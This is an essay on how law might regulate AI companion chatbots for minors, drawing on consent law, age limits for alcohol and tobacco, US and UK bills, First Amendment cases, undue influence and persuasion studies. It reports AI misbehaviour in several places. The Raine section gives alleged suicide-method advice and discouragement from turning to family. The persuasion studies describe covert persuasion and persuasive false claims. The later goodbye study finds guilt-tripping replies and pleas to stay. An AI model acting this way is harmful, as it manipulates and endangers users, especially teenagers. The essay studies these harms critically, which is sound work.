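Suppose the character is Daniel, a 34-year-old writing mentor. A 16-year-old shows him her stories, and he praises them, remembers her deadlines and asks how things are at home. This is much more like a relationship with a coach. The position-of-trust rule would let Daniel keep criticising her dialogue but would stop him from saying that he is falling in love with her. The reason for the rule also applies outside romance, because Daniel could use her trust to persuade her to stay online or buy a subscription. Age-of-consent law is little help there because it regulates sexual activity.

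The company could change Daniel's stated age to 15 and nothing else. If the rule depended on stated age, he would then count as a permitted peer instead of a forbidden mentor. The rule should therefore apply to how the system behaves towards the user, regardless of the age in its profile.

The concern about trust hardly arises with a romance-writing tool, because the tool does not simulate a relationship with the user. If a 16-year-old asks for help with a chapter in which two characters have their first kiss, the tool might suggest a less clumsy last line, but it does not address her as a lover or claim to miss her. Whether it should write sexually explicit scenes for her is a question about content, which the law could treat much as it treats such content in films.

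A writing tool can become a companion if a student writes herself into a romantic story and the tool answers every evening as her boyfriend. To distinguish the two uses, it would help to check whether the system speaks to her directly as a partner, continues the relationship between sessions, or prompts her to return. Regulators can learn very little from the product's name. A ban on all romantic writing would be easier to enforce, but it would block ordinary English homework to stop something that most student writers are not doing.

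### Huntington's case for using family law

The most developed argument for treating AI companions as relationships comes from Clare Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, a draft article that appeared in 2025. She thinks ordinary consumer law, such as product liability, is relevant but not sufficient. People become attached to a companion in a way they don't to a tool for preparing slides, and she argues that family law has long experience with attachment.

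Huntington argues that users' attachment to chatbots is real, though she accepts that the relationship is not reciprocal and that the chatbot gives only an illusion of love. Some users report feeling closer to an AI companion than to their best human friend. Attachment makes people easier to exploit because they depend on the relationship.

In an interview, Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, Huntington points out that the law already regulates relationships, though many people assume they are private and outside the law. It sets a minimum age for marriage, makes parents send their children to school and forbids them to abuse or neglect their children. It often sets rules before any harm occurs, for example by requiring therapists to have training and a licence. She reasons that if the state may protect a person from a more powerful human, it may also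 do so when the more powerful party is a technology company.

That last step depends on identifying the right party. Huntington says in the interview that users may feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot but are really in one with a company. The correction helps because it places the imbalance of power between a teenager and a business seeking profit, since the software itself has no interests that could conflict with hers.

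In Huntington's account, family law lets adults consent to nearly any kind of relationship, including some bad ones, but is more willing to protect children from emotional harm. Her example is an AI companion called "Possessive Boyfriend", whose behaviour she says matched the National Domestic Violence Hotline's list of warning signs one for one. She questions whether a company should be able to sell such a character to a 13-year-old. The company that made it has since restricted minors' access, but she does not think the law should wait for companies to act on their own.

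Huntington is more convincing on why a state may act than on what exactly it should forbid. She acknowledges that emotional abuse is hard to define and that rules against it can run into protections for speech. The rule she borrows most clearly from professional ethics is that a therapist should not combine treatment with romance, sex or friendship. This rule is easy enough to apply to Daniel, but harder to apply to a general chatbot that a lonely teenager starts using as a therapist without telling anyone. Banning friendliness would also make that chatbot a worse tutor and a worse companion.

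A company that takes attachment seriously also has to consider how it ends a relationship. A teenager who has talked to the same character every day for a year could be hurt by losing it overnight, even if the relationship was bad for her. On this view, Character.AI took a sensible precaution when it gradually lowered its daily limit before banning open-ended chat, though there is no good evidence on how gradual the ending needs to be.

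### Objections to treating a chatbot like a coach

One objection to applying these rules to chatbots is that a chatbot is not a person. It cannot feel desire, make a girl pregnant, give her a disease or boast about her at school. Many of the harms that sexual offence laws are meant to prevent are therefore absent, and it would be wrong to copy the criminal penalties. The objection is much weaker against a rule based on exploitation, because a company still designs the chatbot and profits from it. It also undermines the case for a close-in-age exception, because something that is not a person cannot be a peer.

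The objection still has some force. A coach who seduces a swimmer knows what he is doing to her, whereas a chatbot company's employees may not have read any of the conversation, and the user may have been the one who made it romantic. These differences don't lessen the teenager's attachment, but they do make the company less blameworthy than the coach, which supports civil penalties and design duties instead of prison.

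A second concern is that fiction and private exploration are valuable. Teenagers learn about love and sex from novels, films and daydreams as well as from each other, and a made-up conversation may be a safer place to think about them than a chat with a stranger. A gay 15-year-old can practice saying he is gay before telling anyone he knows. American constitutional law gives this concern some weight. In *Carey v. Population Services International*, the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on distributing contraceptives to people under 16 and held that restrictions on minors' privacy must serve a significant state interest that does not exist for adults.

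Unlike a novel, a chatbot answers, adapts and can ask the reader to come back tomorrow. This justifies limits on simulated relationships but not on discussion of sex. Opponents of Canada's 2008 change feared that young people would stop seeking sexual-health advice, and a chatbot that refused all such questions from under-18s would have much the same effect. A chatbot should be able to explain contraception, discuss a crush and help with a love story without acting as the user's partner.

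Some isolated teenagers may also benefit from an AI companion. A young person with no friends nearby benefits little from an exception that permits relationships with peers. The UK government recognised in its June 2026 progress statement on children's online safety that the internet can be particularly important for LGBTQ+ children, who may not find support where they live. People also reported in its consultation that children talk to chatbots about their feelings because doing so feels safe and free from judgement.

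Huntington takes the benefits of AI companions seriously. She tried one herself, texting with it for about 35 minutes on the subway after a bad day at work, and got off feeling better. She also notes that New York State gives free AI companions to older adults, who report good experiences, and that chatbots designed by mental-health experts to follow constrained scripts seem to help some people. None of this shows that a romantic companion helps a lonely 15-year-old. A teenager who is still learning to make friends may respond very differently from a retired person with a settled life, and someone who feels better after one conversation could still become dependent over many conversations.

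The case that chatbots benefit teenagers is strongest when they offer support and weakest when they offer romance. If a teenager gains mostly from having someone to talk to, a rule that bars flirting would preserve most of that benefit. But it may preserve less than regulators hope, because teenagers in Kim and colleagues' experiment preferred the chatbot that talked like a friend.

### The UK plan for a minimum age of 18

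On 15 June 2026, Keir Starmer, then UK prime minister, announced a plan to allow only adults to use "romantic companion" chatbots designed to simulate sexual relationships or role-play. WSGR Data Advisor's *UK announces social media ban and broader online restrictions* (2026) describes the rule as covering chatbots designed to simulate either romantic or sexual relationships, with restrictions on similar intimate functions in other chatbots.

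The government's more detailed response in July used narrower language. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) states that companies will have to keep under-18s out of chatbot services that "primarily offer sexualised content". Other chatbots may admit under-18s but must not offer them features that enable sexually explicit content or sexual role-play. It is therefore unclear whether the age limit would cover a boyfriend character who declares his love every night but never mentions sex.

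Explicit versions of Leo and Daniel would clearly be off limits to minors. The writing tool would have to block explicit scenes but could still help write a first kiss. The age limit might not cover a chaste but possessive Leo or Daniel, even though the reasons behind the position-of-trust rule apply to both. New York's ban on simulated emotional relationships addresses that problem more directly.

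The UK government recognises the problem of attachment but proposes to address it differently, by requiring all chatbots in scope to introduce regular breaks for under-18s. An expert panel would advise on how often and how long. In the consultation, 80% of those who answered the full questionnaire, and 68% of respondents aged 16 to 21, saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. These people chose to respond, so the figures do not represent the whole country. A break may help someone who has lost track of time, but a user attached to a chatbot boyfriend can return to the same relationship afterwards.

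Critics have made a similar point about the age limit. The law firm CMS reports the argument that a ban on chatbots built mainly for sex or romance could miss general companion apps, including those that let users create their own characters. Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues, in *Young people have bigger worries about AI*, call the limit reasonable but say it addresses only a small part of the risks to young people.

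The general age of consent in the UK is 16, so a 17-year-old may lawfully have sex but would not be able to use a sexual chatbot. A limit of 18 makes sense if the worry is exploitation, since Canada also lets 17-year-olds choose their partners but protects them from people in positions of trust until 18. It also makes sense if lawmakers see the chatbot as a form of pornography. The July wording suggests that the government was thinking about sexual content at least as much as the company's power over the user.

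The rule does not appear to be in force yet. The July response promised regulations on social media by the end of 2026 and further regulations within a year, and left the definition of the chatbots covered until later. In December, the government, now led by Andy Burnham, published the social media regulations, which would bar under-16s from the main platforms from 26 May 2027 (Smalley, 2026, *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media*). A consultation on chatbots opened at about the same time and closes on 26 January 2027, but *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) describes it as covering illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, and not the minimum age. On the July timetable, regulations on romantic chatbots would be due by mid-2027.

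## Restricted product sales and the seller's duty

The UK's planned age limit for sexualised chatbots resembles the rules for alcohol and tobacco more than the law of consent, because it sets a single minimum age and puts the duty on the company.

### How shops keep beer and cigarettes from minors

Congress raised the drinking age indirectly, through a 1984 law that withheld some federal highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. By 1988 every state had complied. In December 2019, Congress banned tobacco sales to anyone under 21 nationwide.

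These rules are easy to apply because a sale happens at one moment and the clerk can see what the customer is buying. When a customer brings a six-pack of beer to the counter, the clerk checks her driving licence and either sells her the beer or refuses. Since 2024, tobacco sellers have had to check photo identification for every customer under 30, so a clerk who mistakes a 20-year-old for 28 should still ask for proof of age.

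Most of the liability for an underage sale falls on the shop. Inspectors send in underage decoys, and a shop that sells to them can be fined or lose its licence. States also punish minors for possessing alcohol, and some do the same for tobacco, but federal tobacco law penalises only the retailer. Penalising the retailer makes sense if the aim is to protect the buyer. It is also efficient, because one shop may serve hundreds of teenagers and has much more to lose than the profit on a packet of cigarettes.

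### What minimum ages have achieved

Carpenter and Dobkin (2009), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, measured the effect of the drinking age by comparing people just under 21 with people just over it. The two groups are nearly identical, on average, except that the older group can legally buy alcohol. If deaths jump at 21, alcohol is the likely cause.

They found that people drank on 21% more days at age 21, and that the death rate rose by 9%. The extra deaths, roughly eight a year per 100,000 people of that age, came mainly from traffic crashes, suicides and alcohol itself.

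This is strong evidence that the ban saves lives while it applies, but it doesn't show that 21 is the right age. A lower limit might move the jump in deaths to an earlier birthday. Carpenter and Dobkin's later review, *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health* (2011), addresses that question by comparing states that changed their limits at different times. Letting people aged 18 to 20 drink raised night-time traffic deaths in that age group by about 17%.

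The evidence on tobacco is more mixed. In *Do Tobacco 21 Laws Work?*, Hansen, Sabia and colleagues (2023) found that smoking among people aged 18 to 20 fell by roughly two to four percentage points in states that raised the minimum purchase age to 21 before Congress did. But Macinko and Silver (2018) found that teenage tobacco use in New York City did not decline faster after the city raised its minimum age in 2014.

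Hansen and colleagues also found less smoking among 16- and 17-year-olds, who could not legally buy cigarettes even under the old limit. This is probably because many minors get cigarettes from friends, and a 17-year-old has classmates who are 18 but knows fewer people who are 21. For this reason, the Institute of Medicine predicted in 2015 that a limit of 21 would have its largest effect on those aged 15 to 17.

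An age limit can work even if shops sometimes sell to minors. Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of California's 'Tobacco 21' Law*, reported that the share of shops that sold to decoys under 18 fell from 10.3% to 5.7% after the state raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. At the lower rate, a teenager who picked shops at random would need about 18 attempts on average to buy tobacco. But teenagers ask each other which shops will sell to them, so one careless shop can supply many students at a school.

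Supply through friends and relatives would be harder to control for AI than for cigarettes. An older brother who gets cigarettes for his sister has to pay for every packet, but if he shares the password to an adult chatbot account, she can use it every night at no further cost to him.

### How a chatbot differs from beer

Ordinary beer contains alcohol whatever the buyer wants it for, but what a chatbot provides depends on what the user asks for. A 15-year-old can ask it for help with algebra and for comfort in the same evening. A ban on the chatbot would take away both, whereas a ban on beer does not affect her schoolwork.

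Companies can sell a separate version of a chatbot for minors, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT for Teens, much as brewers sell alcohol-free beer. Brewers know to remove the alcohol, but the harmful part of a chatbot might be its memory, flattery, romance, constant availability or some combination. Researchers have barely begun to test these features separately.

A chatbot also generates its replies only when somebody sends a message, so nobody can inspect them in advance. More than 20 US states require age checks on websites where a substantial share of the content, usually a third, is pornographic. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) points out that such a threshold is meaningless for a system with no stock of content to measure. An inspector can still pose as a minor and see how the chatbot responds, but a good result in one conversation does not guarantee a good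 result in the next.

A chatbot company deals with the same user for months, so a single age check at sign-up is less adequate than one at a shop counter. The company's position is closer to a bartender's. Most states forbid bars to keep serving a visibly drunk customer of any age.

The evidence of harm from AI companions is also much thinner than for alcohol, though an age limit could help improve it. If a law opened AI companions to people on their 18th birthday, researchers could copy Carpenter and Dobkin's method and look for a jump in, say, hospital visits for self-harm. Other things also change at 18, including access to adult social media accounts and some gambling, so a jump would be harder to interpret than one at 21.

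### Homework help in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Adam's Law is named after him. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and that within months it had become his closest confidant. According to their complaint, he told it about his suicidal thoughts, and it gave him information about methods, discouraged him from turning to his family and offered to help with a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but that no safeguard ended the conversations.

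OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it argued that his suicidal thoughts predated his use of ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required a parent's consent for under-18s and prohibited use for self-harm.

If the parents' account is accurate, a check at the point of sale would have come too early to detect the risk. In September, a clerk would have seen a boy who wanted help with his homework. By the time he was confiding in the product, there was no new sale to refuse. An age check would not have excluded him either, since OpenAI admitted teenagers from 13. At most, it would have led the company to treat him as a 16-year-old.

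OpenAI's argument about its terms would be little defence for a beer seller, because a shop that sells beer to a 15-year-old cannot excuse the sale by pointing to a sign that forbids her to come in. The alleged 377 flags matter more because they suggest that the company had information that should have changed its behaviour, as a bartender does when a customer is too drunk to stand.

### Bans on offering companions to minors

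The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank, has drafted a model state law that treats AI companions much like cigarettes. EPPC's *Model Legislation* (2025) would make companion platforms verify ages, exclude everyone under 18 and delete the identifying information afterwards. It would also invalidate any contract a minor signed for an account, instead of leaving the minor to cancel it. Parents could sue, and EPPC recommends $10,000 per incident.

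The bill identifies companions by features such as human-like traits and messages the user did not ask for. It deliberately leaves out general-purpose chatbots, so the algebra tutor stays available. But the bill would probably not have applied to Adam Raine, since EPPC gives ChatGPT as an example of a multipurpose chatbot.

The *GUARD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, may reach further. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate in May 2026 covers chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and also either show persistent affection, engage with the user's "emotional disclosures", or keep up a persona presented as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts for these chatbots until users proved they were adults, and a typed birthdate would not be enough. Minors could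 not use the chatbots even with a parent's permission. Each violation could cost a company up to $250,000.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT is a companion under that definition. When a 15-year-old tells it about her parents' divorce and it answers kindly, it is engaging with an emotional disclosure but perhaps not simulating a relationship. A cautious company could avoid the question by making the chatbot change the subject whenever a minor seemed upset, but that would be a poor way to treat someone who needs help.

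A separate part of the GUARD Act avoids this problem because it covers every general chatbot. Offering a chatbot would be a crime if the provider knew, or recklessly ignored, that it solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide. The Raines' allegations would fit that provision better than the companion ban, although prosecutors would have to prove what the company knew.

The committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, Senator Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The full Senate had apparently not voted on it by mid-September. The bill also competes with other legislation. In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots that conflict with a package the House had already passed, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears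 Panel*.

The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that civil liberties groups consider the bill's language too broad. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that many chatbot bills copy age checks and blanket bans that had already proved ineffective for social media. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The committee did narrow the bill before approving it, requiring age checks only for companion chatbots instead of all general chatbots.

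Any such definition also gives companies a reason to lobby. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their main products. Brewers have no comparable opportunity because there is no serious dispute about what counts as beer.

### Connecticut's rejected capability test

Connecticut considered a much wider ban and then dropped it. A committee bill of April 2026 would have barred companies from offering minors an AI companion if it was reasonably foreseeable that the companion was capable of any of eight kinds of conduct. These included encouraging self-harm, engaging in romance, and putting validation of the user's beliefs above accuracy or safety, according to an official analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

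A test of capability is very hard for a language model to pass because its replies vary and a persistent user can sometimes get around its safeguards. If a model encourages self-harm in one conversation out of a million, it is capable of doing so, and its maker can surely foresee that. The test could therefore have excluded even chatbots that almost never give harmful replies.

The Connecticut Senate replaced the test on 21 April, the House agreed on 1 May and the governor signed the bill on 27 May, according to the legislature's record, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The final law, *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), allows a company to offer minors an AI companion if it has measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent harmful conduct.

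Some descriptions of the new law still use the old test. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) kept the word "capable" in its summary of the amended bill, although its detailed account gives the new standard. Tobey and colleagues' comparison of state laws also attributes the foreseeability test to Connecticut. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, warned in May that the law might effectively ban chatbots for under-18s, partly because developers struggle to prevent particular outputs. That warning fits the committee's bill much better than the law that passed.

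The final list of forbidden conduct is still long. A companion may not mimic a romantic relationship with a minor, praise her excessively, act lonely when she wants to stop talking, or tell her she must buy something to continue the relationship. It also may not encourage her to hide things from her parents, which is close to what the Raines allege.

The phrase "industry standards" is the weak point in Connecticut's law, because a company with poor safeguards may comply if every other company's safeguards are also poor. American negligence law long ago rejected the idea that following industry practice is always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although most tugs had none, because a whole industry can lag behind what is prudent. Connecticut's standard may become stricter as companies publish better tests, but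 the law does not specify who decides when that has happened.

Enforcement also became weaker. The committee's bill would have let families sue for damages, including punitive damages, but the final act leaves enforcement of its protections for minors to the state attorney general. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, *SB 5 in Five*, the act does not define terms such as "inappropriate emotional dependence." The rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

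### Safety standards and recalls

Regulators let people use cars and medicines but can order a dangerous one off the market. *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution (Bernstein, 2026), proposes the same approach for AI companions. Before launch, a company would have to show that its bot stayed within guardrails, did not encourage excessive use and did not displace human relationships. After launch, it would report harms and patterns of use to a regulator with the power to order a recall.

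A chatbot company could recall a harmful feature without removing the whole product, by sending an update that disables it, just as carmakers already fix some faults by updating a vehicle's software. Bernstein expects most recalls to be voluntary, as they are for cars, because companies act early when they know that a regulator can force them to. She also argues that a common standard would protect careful companies, which now risk losing users to rivals with more addictive products.

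A duty to report might have made a difference in a case like the one the Raines describe. If companies had to disclose how often their systems flagged minors' messages and what happened next, a regulator could look for conversations that continued after hundreds of flags.

Safety is harder to prove. A drug company can run a trial with a clear outcome, such as blood pressure after 12 weeks. A company might have to follow teenagers for years to show that an AI companion does not displace human relationships, and it would probably have replaced the model several times before the results came in. Regulators would need quicker measures, perhaps changes in time spent with friends over a few months, and would have to accept that these could miss slower effects.

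Bernstein also describes bans such as the GUARD Act as recalls in effect, because a company can redesign its product and return to the market. The comparison is only partly right. A recalled car comes back as a safer car, but the GUARD Act contains no test that a companion for minors could pass, so a bot could return only by ceasing to be a companion. A true recall law would have to define how a safe companion behaves, and Bernstein leaves much of that definition to a future regulator.

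The table applies each design to the facts alleged in *Raine*, although none was in force at the time.

| Design | Company's main duty | Would it cover the alleged facts? |
|---|---|---|
| EPPC model bill | Keep minors off companion platforms | Probably not, because it leaves out general-purpose chatbots |
| GUARD Act | Keep minors away from companions, and do not knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that induces suicide | Possibly under the companion ban, more likely under the criminal provision |
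| Connecticut's committee bill | Do not offer minors a bot foreseeably capable of harm | Probably |
| Connecticut's final law | Take preventive measures that meet industry standards | Probably, but OpenAI could win if its measures matched the industry's |
| Recall system | Show safety, report harms, and fix or withdraw the product | Yes, if the regulator treated ChatGPT as a companion and had the reports |

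### What the First Amendment permits

Unlike a ban on beer sales to minors, a ban on minors' conversations with AI probably raises free speech concerns. The US Supreme Court has treated sexual and non-sexual material very differently.

In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Long Island lunch-counter owner who had sold sexual magazines to a 16-year-old. The magazines were legal for adults, but the court allowed New York to treat them as obscene for minors if legislators could rationally think them harmful. Like an alcohol rule, the law punished the seller, excused an honest mistake after a reasonable attempt to check the buyer's age, and left parents free to buy the magazines for their children.

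*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) limited that approach. California had banned the sale of certain violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The court struck the law down. Violence, unlike sex, had never been a category of speech that states could withhold from minors, so California had to satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a law that restricts no more speech than necessary. The court wanted evidence that the games caused harm, but California's psychological studies showed correlations at best.

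California had also argued that games were different because players took part in the violence. Justice Scalia answered that books had long let readers make choices that determined the plot. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but warned against assuming that new technology was like the old. An AI companion is a better example of his point than the games of 2011 because, unlike a book, it can store a teenager's secrets and prompt her to explain a long absence.

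In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify that visitors were adults. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny and requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The majority reasoned that minors had no right to the material, so a state could demand proof of age, and that the burden on adults was incidental. It noted that Texas already required such proof for alcohol and tobacco.

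Supporters of AI companion bans read *Paxton* broadly. EPPC quotes the court's statement that "adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification" and thinks judges could apply the same easier test to AI companions. On this reading, showing identification is an ordinary inconvenience, and it matters little whether the age limit protects minors from pornography or from emotional dependence.

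On the narrow reading, *Paxton* depends on *Ginsberg*. A state may require age checks only for material it may keep from minors, and it may keep sexual material from them. An AI companion that discusses homework and loneliness offers nothing obscene. If its words are speech, *Brown* would apply, and the state would need evidence that companions cause harm to minors, which California lacked for violent video games.

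The narrow reading seems closer to the court's reasoning, because the majority began from the fact that minors had no right to the material. A state can probably restrict explicit chatbots on either reading, but the difference matters a great deal for a chatbot that plays a possessive boyfriend without sexual content. *Paxton* does not seem to have made every protection for minors easy to defend. FPF noted in 2026 that a court had recently blocked a Virginia rule comparable to Connecticut's default limit of one hour a day on minors' personalised social media feeds. California's Adam's Law uses similar default time limits for chatbots.

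All of this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its chatbot companions. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. She let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. But she allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech, which could matter even if a chatbot has no rights. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

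Bernstein writes that courts have so far declined to treat companion output as protected speech, but she cites only *Garcia* for this, so the question is less settled than she suggests. She also relies on a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor through defective design. That verdict supports her argument that companies can be held liable for how they design products, but a jury does not decide how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

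EPPC advises states to regulate features instead of content, and some features are easy to separate from content. A midnight notification, for example, is a feature whatever its wording. Affection is harder to separate because an AI companion shows it mainly by saying affectionate things. A judge could easily conclude that a ban on "responses suggesting affection", in the GUARD Act's words, restricts speech because of its meaning. Connecticut's rule against telling a minor that she must buy a gift to save the relationship is probably among the easiest to defend, since it restricts a misleading sales tactic, which states have long been allowed to punish.

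## Persuasion that adapts to the user, and whether adults need the same protection

Alcohol and cars do not adapt to what a person says or feels, so lawmakers could treat them as fixed products and ask only whether a person was old enough for them. A chatbot can adjust to one person's replies over months. If a 15-year-old writes more whenever the conversation turns to her mother, a companion chatbot with memory can bring up her mother again the next day. It can also return to the topics that keep her 45-year-old father writing, and being an adult does not make him immune.

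People also adapt their persuasion to the listener, which is partly why the position-of-trust rule suits companion chatbots better than the age rules for driving or buying alcohol. But the position-of-trust rule depends on the young person's age, whereas contract law's doctrine of undue influence also protects adults.

### Undue influence

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, another summary of American law, describes undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or who has good reason, because of their relationship, to expect the persuader to look after her welfare.

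Incapacity depends on the condition of the weaker party, so a 15-year-old can cancel her phone contract even if the company did nothing wrong. Her 70-year-old grandfather, who is of sound mind, has no such right. But if a carer keeps his family away and presses him to sign over his house, he can ask a court to undo the gift because of what the carer did.

In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California teacher resigned after two school officials came to his apartment and told him to do so at once. He had gone about 40 hours without sleep after an arrest. The court let him try to undo the resignation and listed warning signs of undue influence, including an unusual time or place, a demand to finish immediately, and the absence of outside advisers. A companion chatbot that urges a lonely user to buy something at 2 a.m. shows several of these signs, although the user chose the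 time.

English courts make such claims easier to prove. If one person trusted another and the transaction is hard to explain by ordinary motives, the stronger party must show that the weaker one decided freely, usually by pointing to independent advice. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman gave large sums to the head of a religious sisterhood whose rules forbade members to seek outside advice without permission. The court thought she could have undone the gifts, even though the head had acted in good faith. She lost because she did not sue until about six years after leaving.

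Suppose a 68-year-old widower talks to a companion chatbot every night and spends $4,000 on virtual gifts after the chatbot tells him how lonely it gets. A court that treated the chatbot's words as the company's conduct could well ask the company to explain those payments, though a $20 subscription would need no explanation.

The doctrine of undue influence has the same weakness as a minor's right to cancel, since it undoes transactions after they happen. If the widower spends no money but loses three hours of sleep a night, there is no transaction to undo. The doctrine is more useful to lawmakers as a description of bad conduct, such as isolating or rushing people, that they can forbid in advance.

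### Advertising to children

Advertising law already combines rules for everyone with extra rules for children. False advertising is unlawful whatever the customer's age. American television channels must also limit advertisements during children's programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays. They may not show a programme's characters selling products during or right next to that programme.

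The time limits rest largely on incapacity, because young children may not realise that an advertisement is trying to sell them something. The reason for the rule about characters is closer to undue influence, since the advertiser would be using a child's trust in, say, a beloved cartoon dog. Other places have gone further. Quebec bans most commercial advertising aimed at children under 13, and the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling.

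The first reason weakens as children grow up, since teenagers understand what advertisements are for, but the second weakens much less. When an AI companion that someone has confided in for months recommends a paid upgrade, there may be no separate advertisement to notice, and a 40-year-old could miss the sales pitch as easily as a 14-year-old.

### AI against expert persuaders

Recent experiments show that AI can persuade adults very effectively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 adults. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with AI about a non-political topic.

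The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Relative to the comparison group, they moved opinion by 8.3 points, while randomly chosen members of the public moved it by 4.7. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching did not significantly help the 43 debaters who returned for a second experiment, even though they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

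AI's advantage over the coached debaters seems to have come from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, the advantage disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

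In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a professional canvasser. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on giving when people received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

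Although AI was more persuasive than the debaters, the listeners were not necessarily helpless. Many kept their views, and changing one's mind after hearing 37 claims about rail policy is often sensible. The finding that false claims persuade as well as true ones is more worrying, because it implies that adults cannot protect themselves simply by judging what they read.

None of this required knowing the user for long. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that studies conflict on whether personalisation helps AI persuade. One found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects.

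### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a more familiar chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used AI could transfer their preferences from their usual chatbot, and everyone used the new service for four weeks before the experiment began.

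For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

The covert campaign shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, these shifts would equal about 1 and 21 percentage points of the vote.

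The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When the subject came up, the chatbot usually wrote only a few sentences about it. People whose habits created more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the others, but their views did not change any more.

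Some users also sensed that something was wrong. Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they had not used it any less during the experiment.

This is fairly reassuring about secret political campaigns, but less so about companion chatbots, where the company's main interest is keeping the user talking. A chatbot has to wait for a relevant conversation to mention basic income, but it can suggest that it understands a user best whenever she talks about her loneliness or tries to leave.

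### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user leaves a conversation. They first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing it. The rate ranged from about 12% to 23% across three sets of conversations and rose above half in some of the longest conversations.

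They then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and checked the replies for manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or pretending to hold them back.

| App | Goodbyes that drew a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
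| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a company can build a companion that does not press users to stay. The apps may have changed since 2025, and the test cannot show whether anyone designed the replies to keep users. A chatbot trained on romantic fiction might produce pleas to stay without any instruction from the company.

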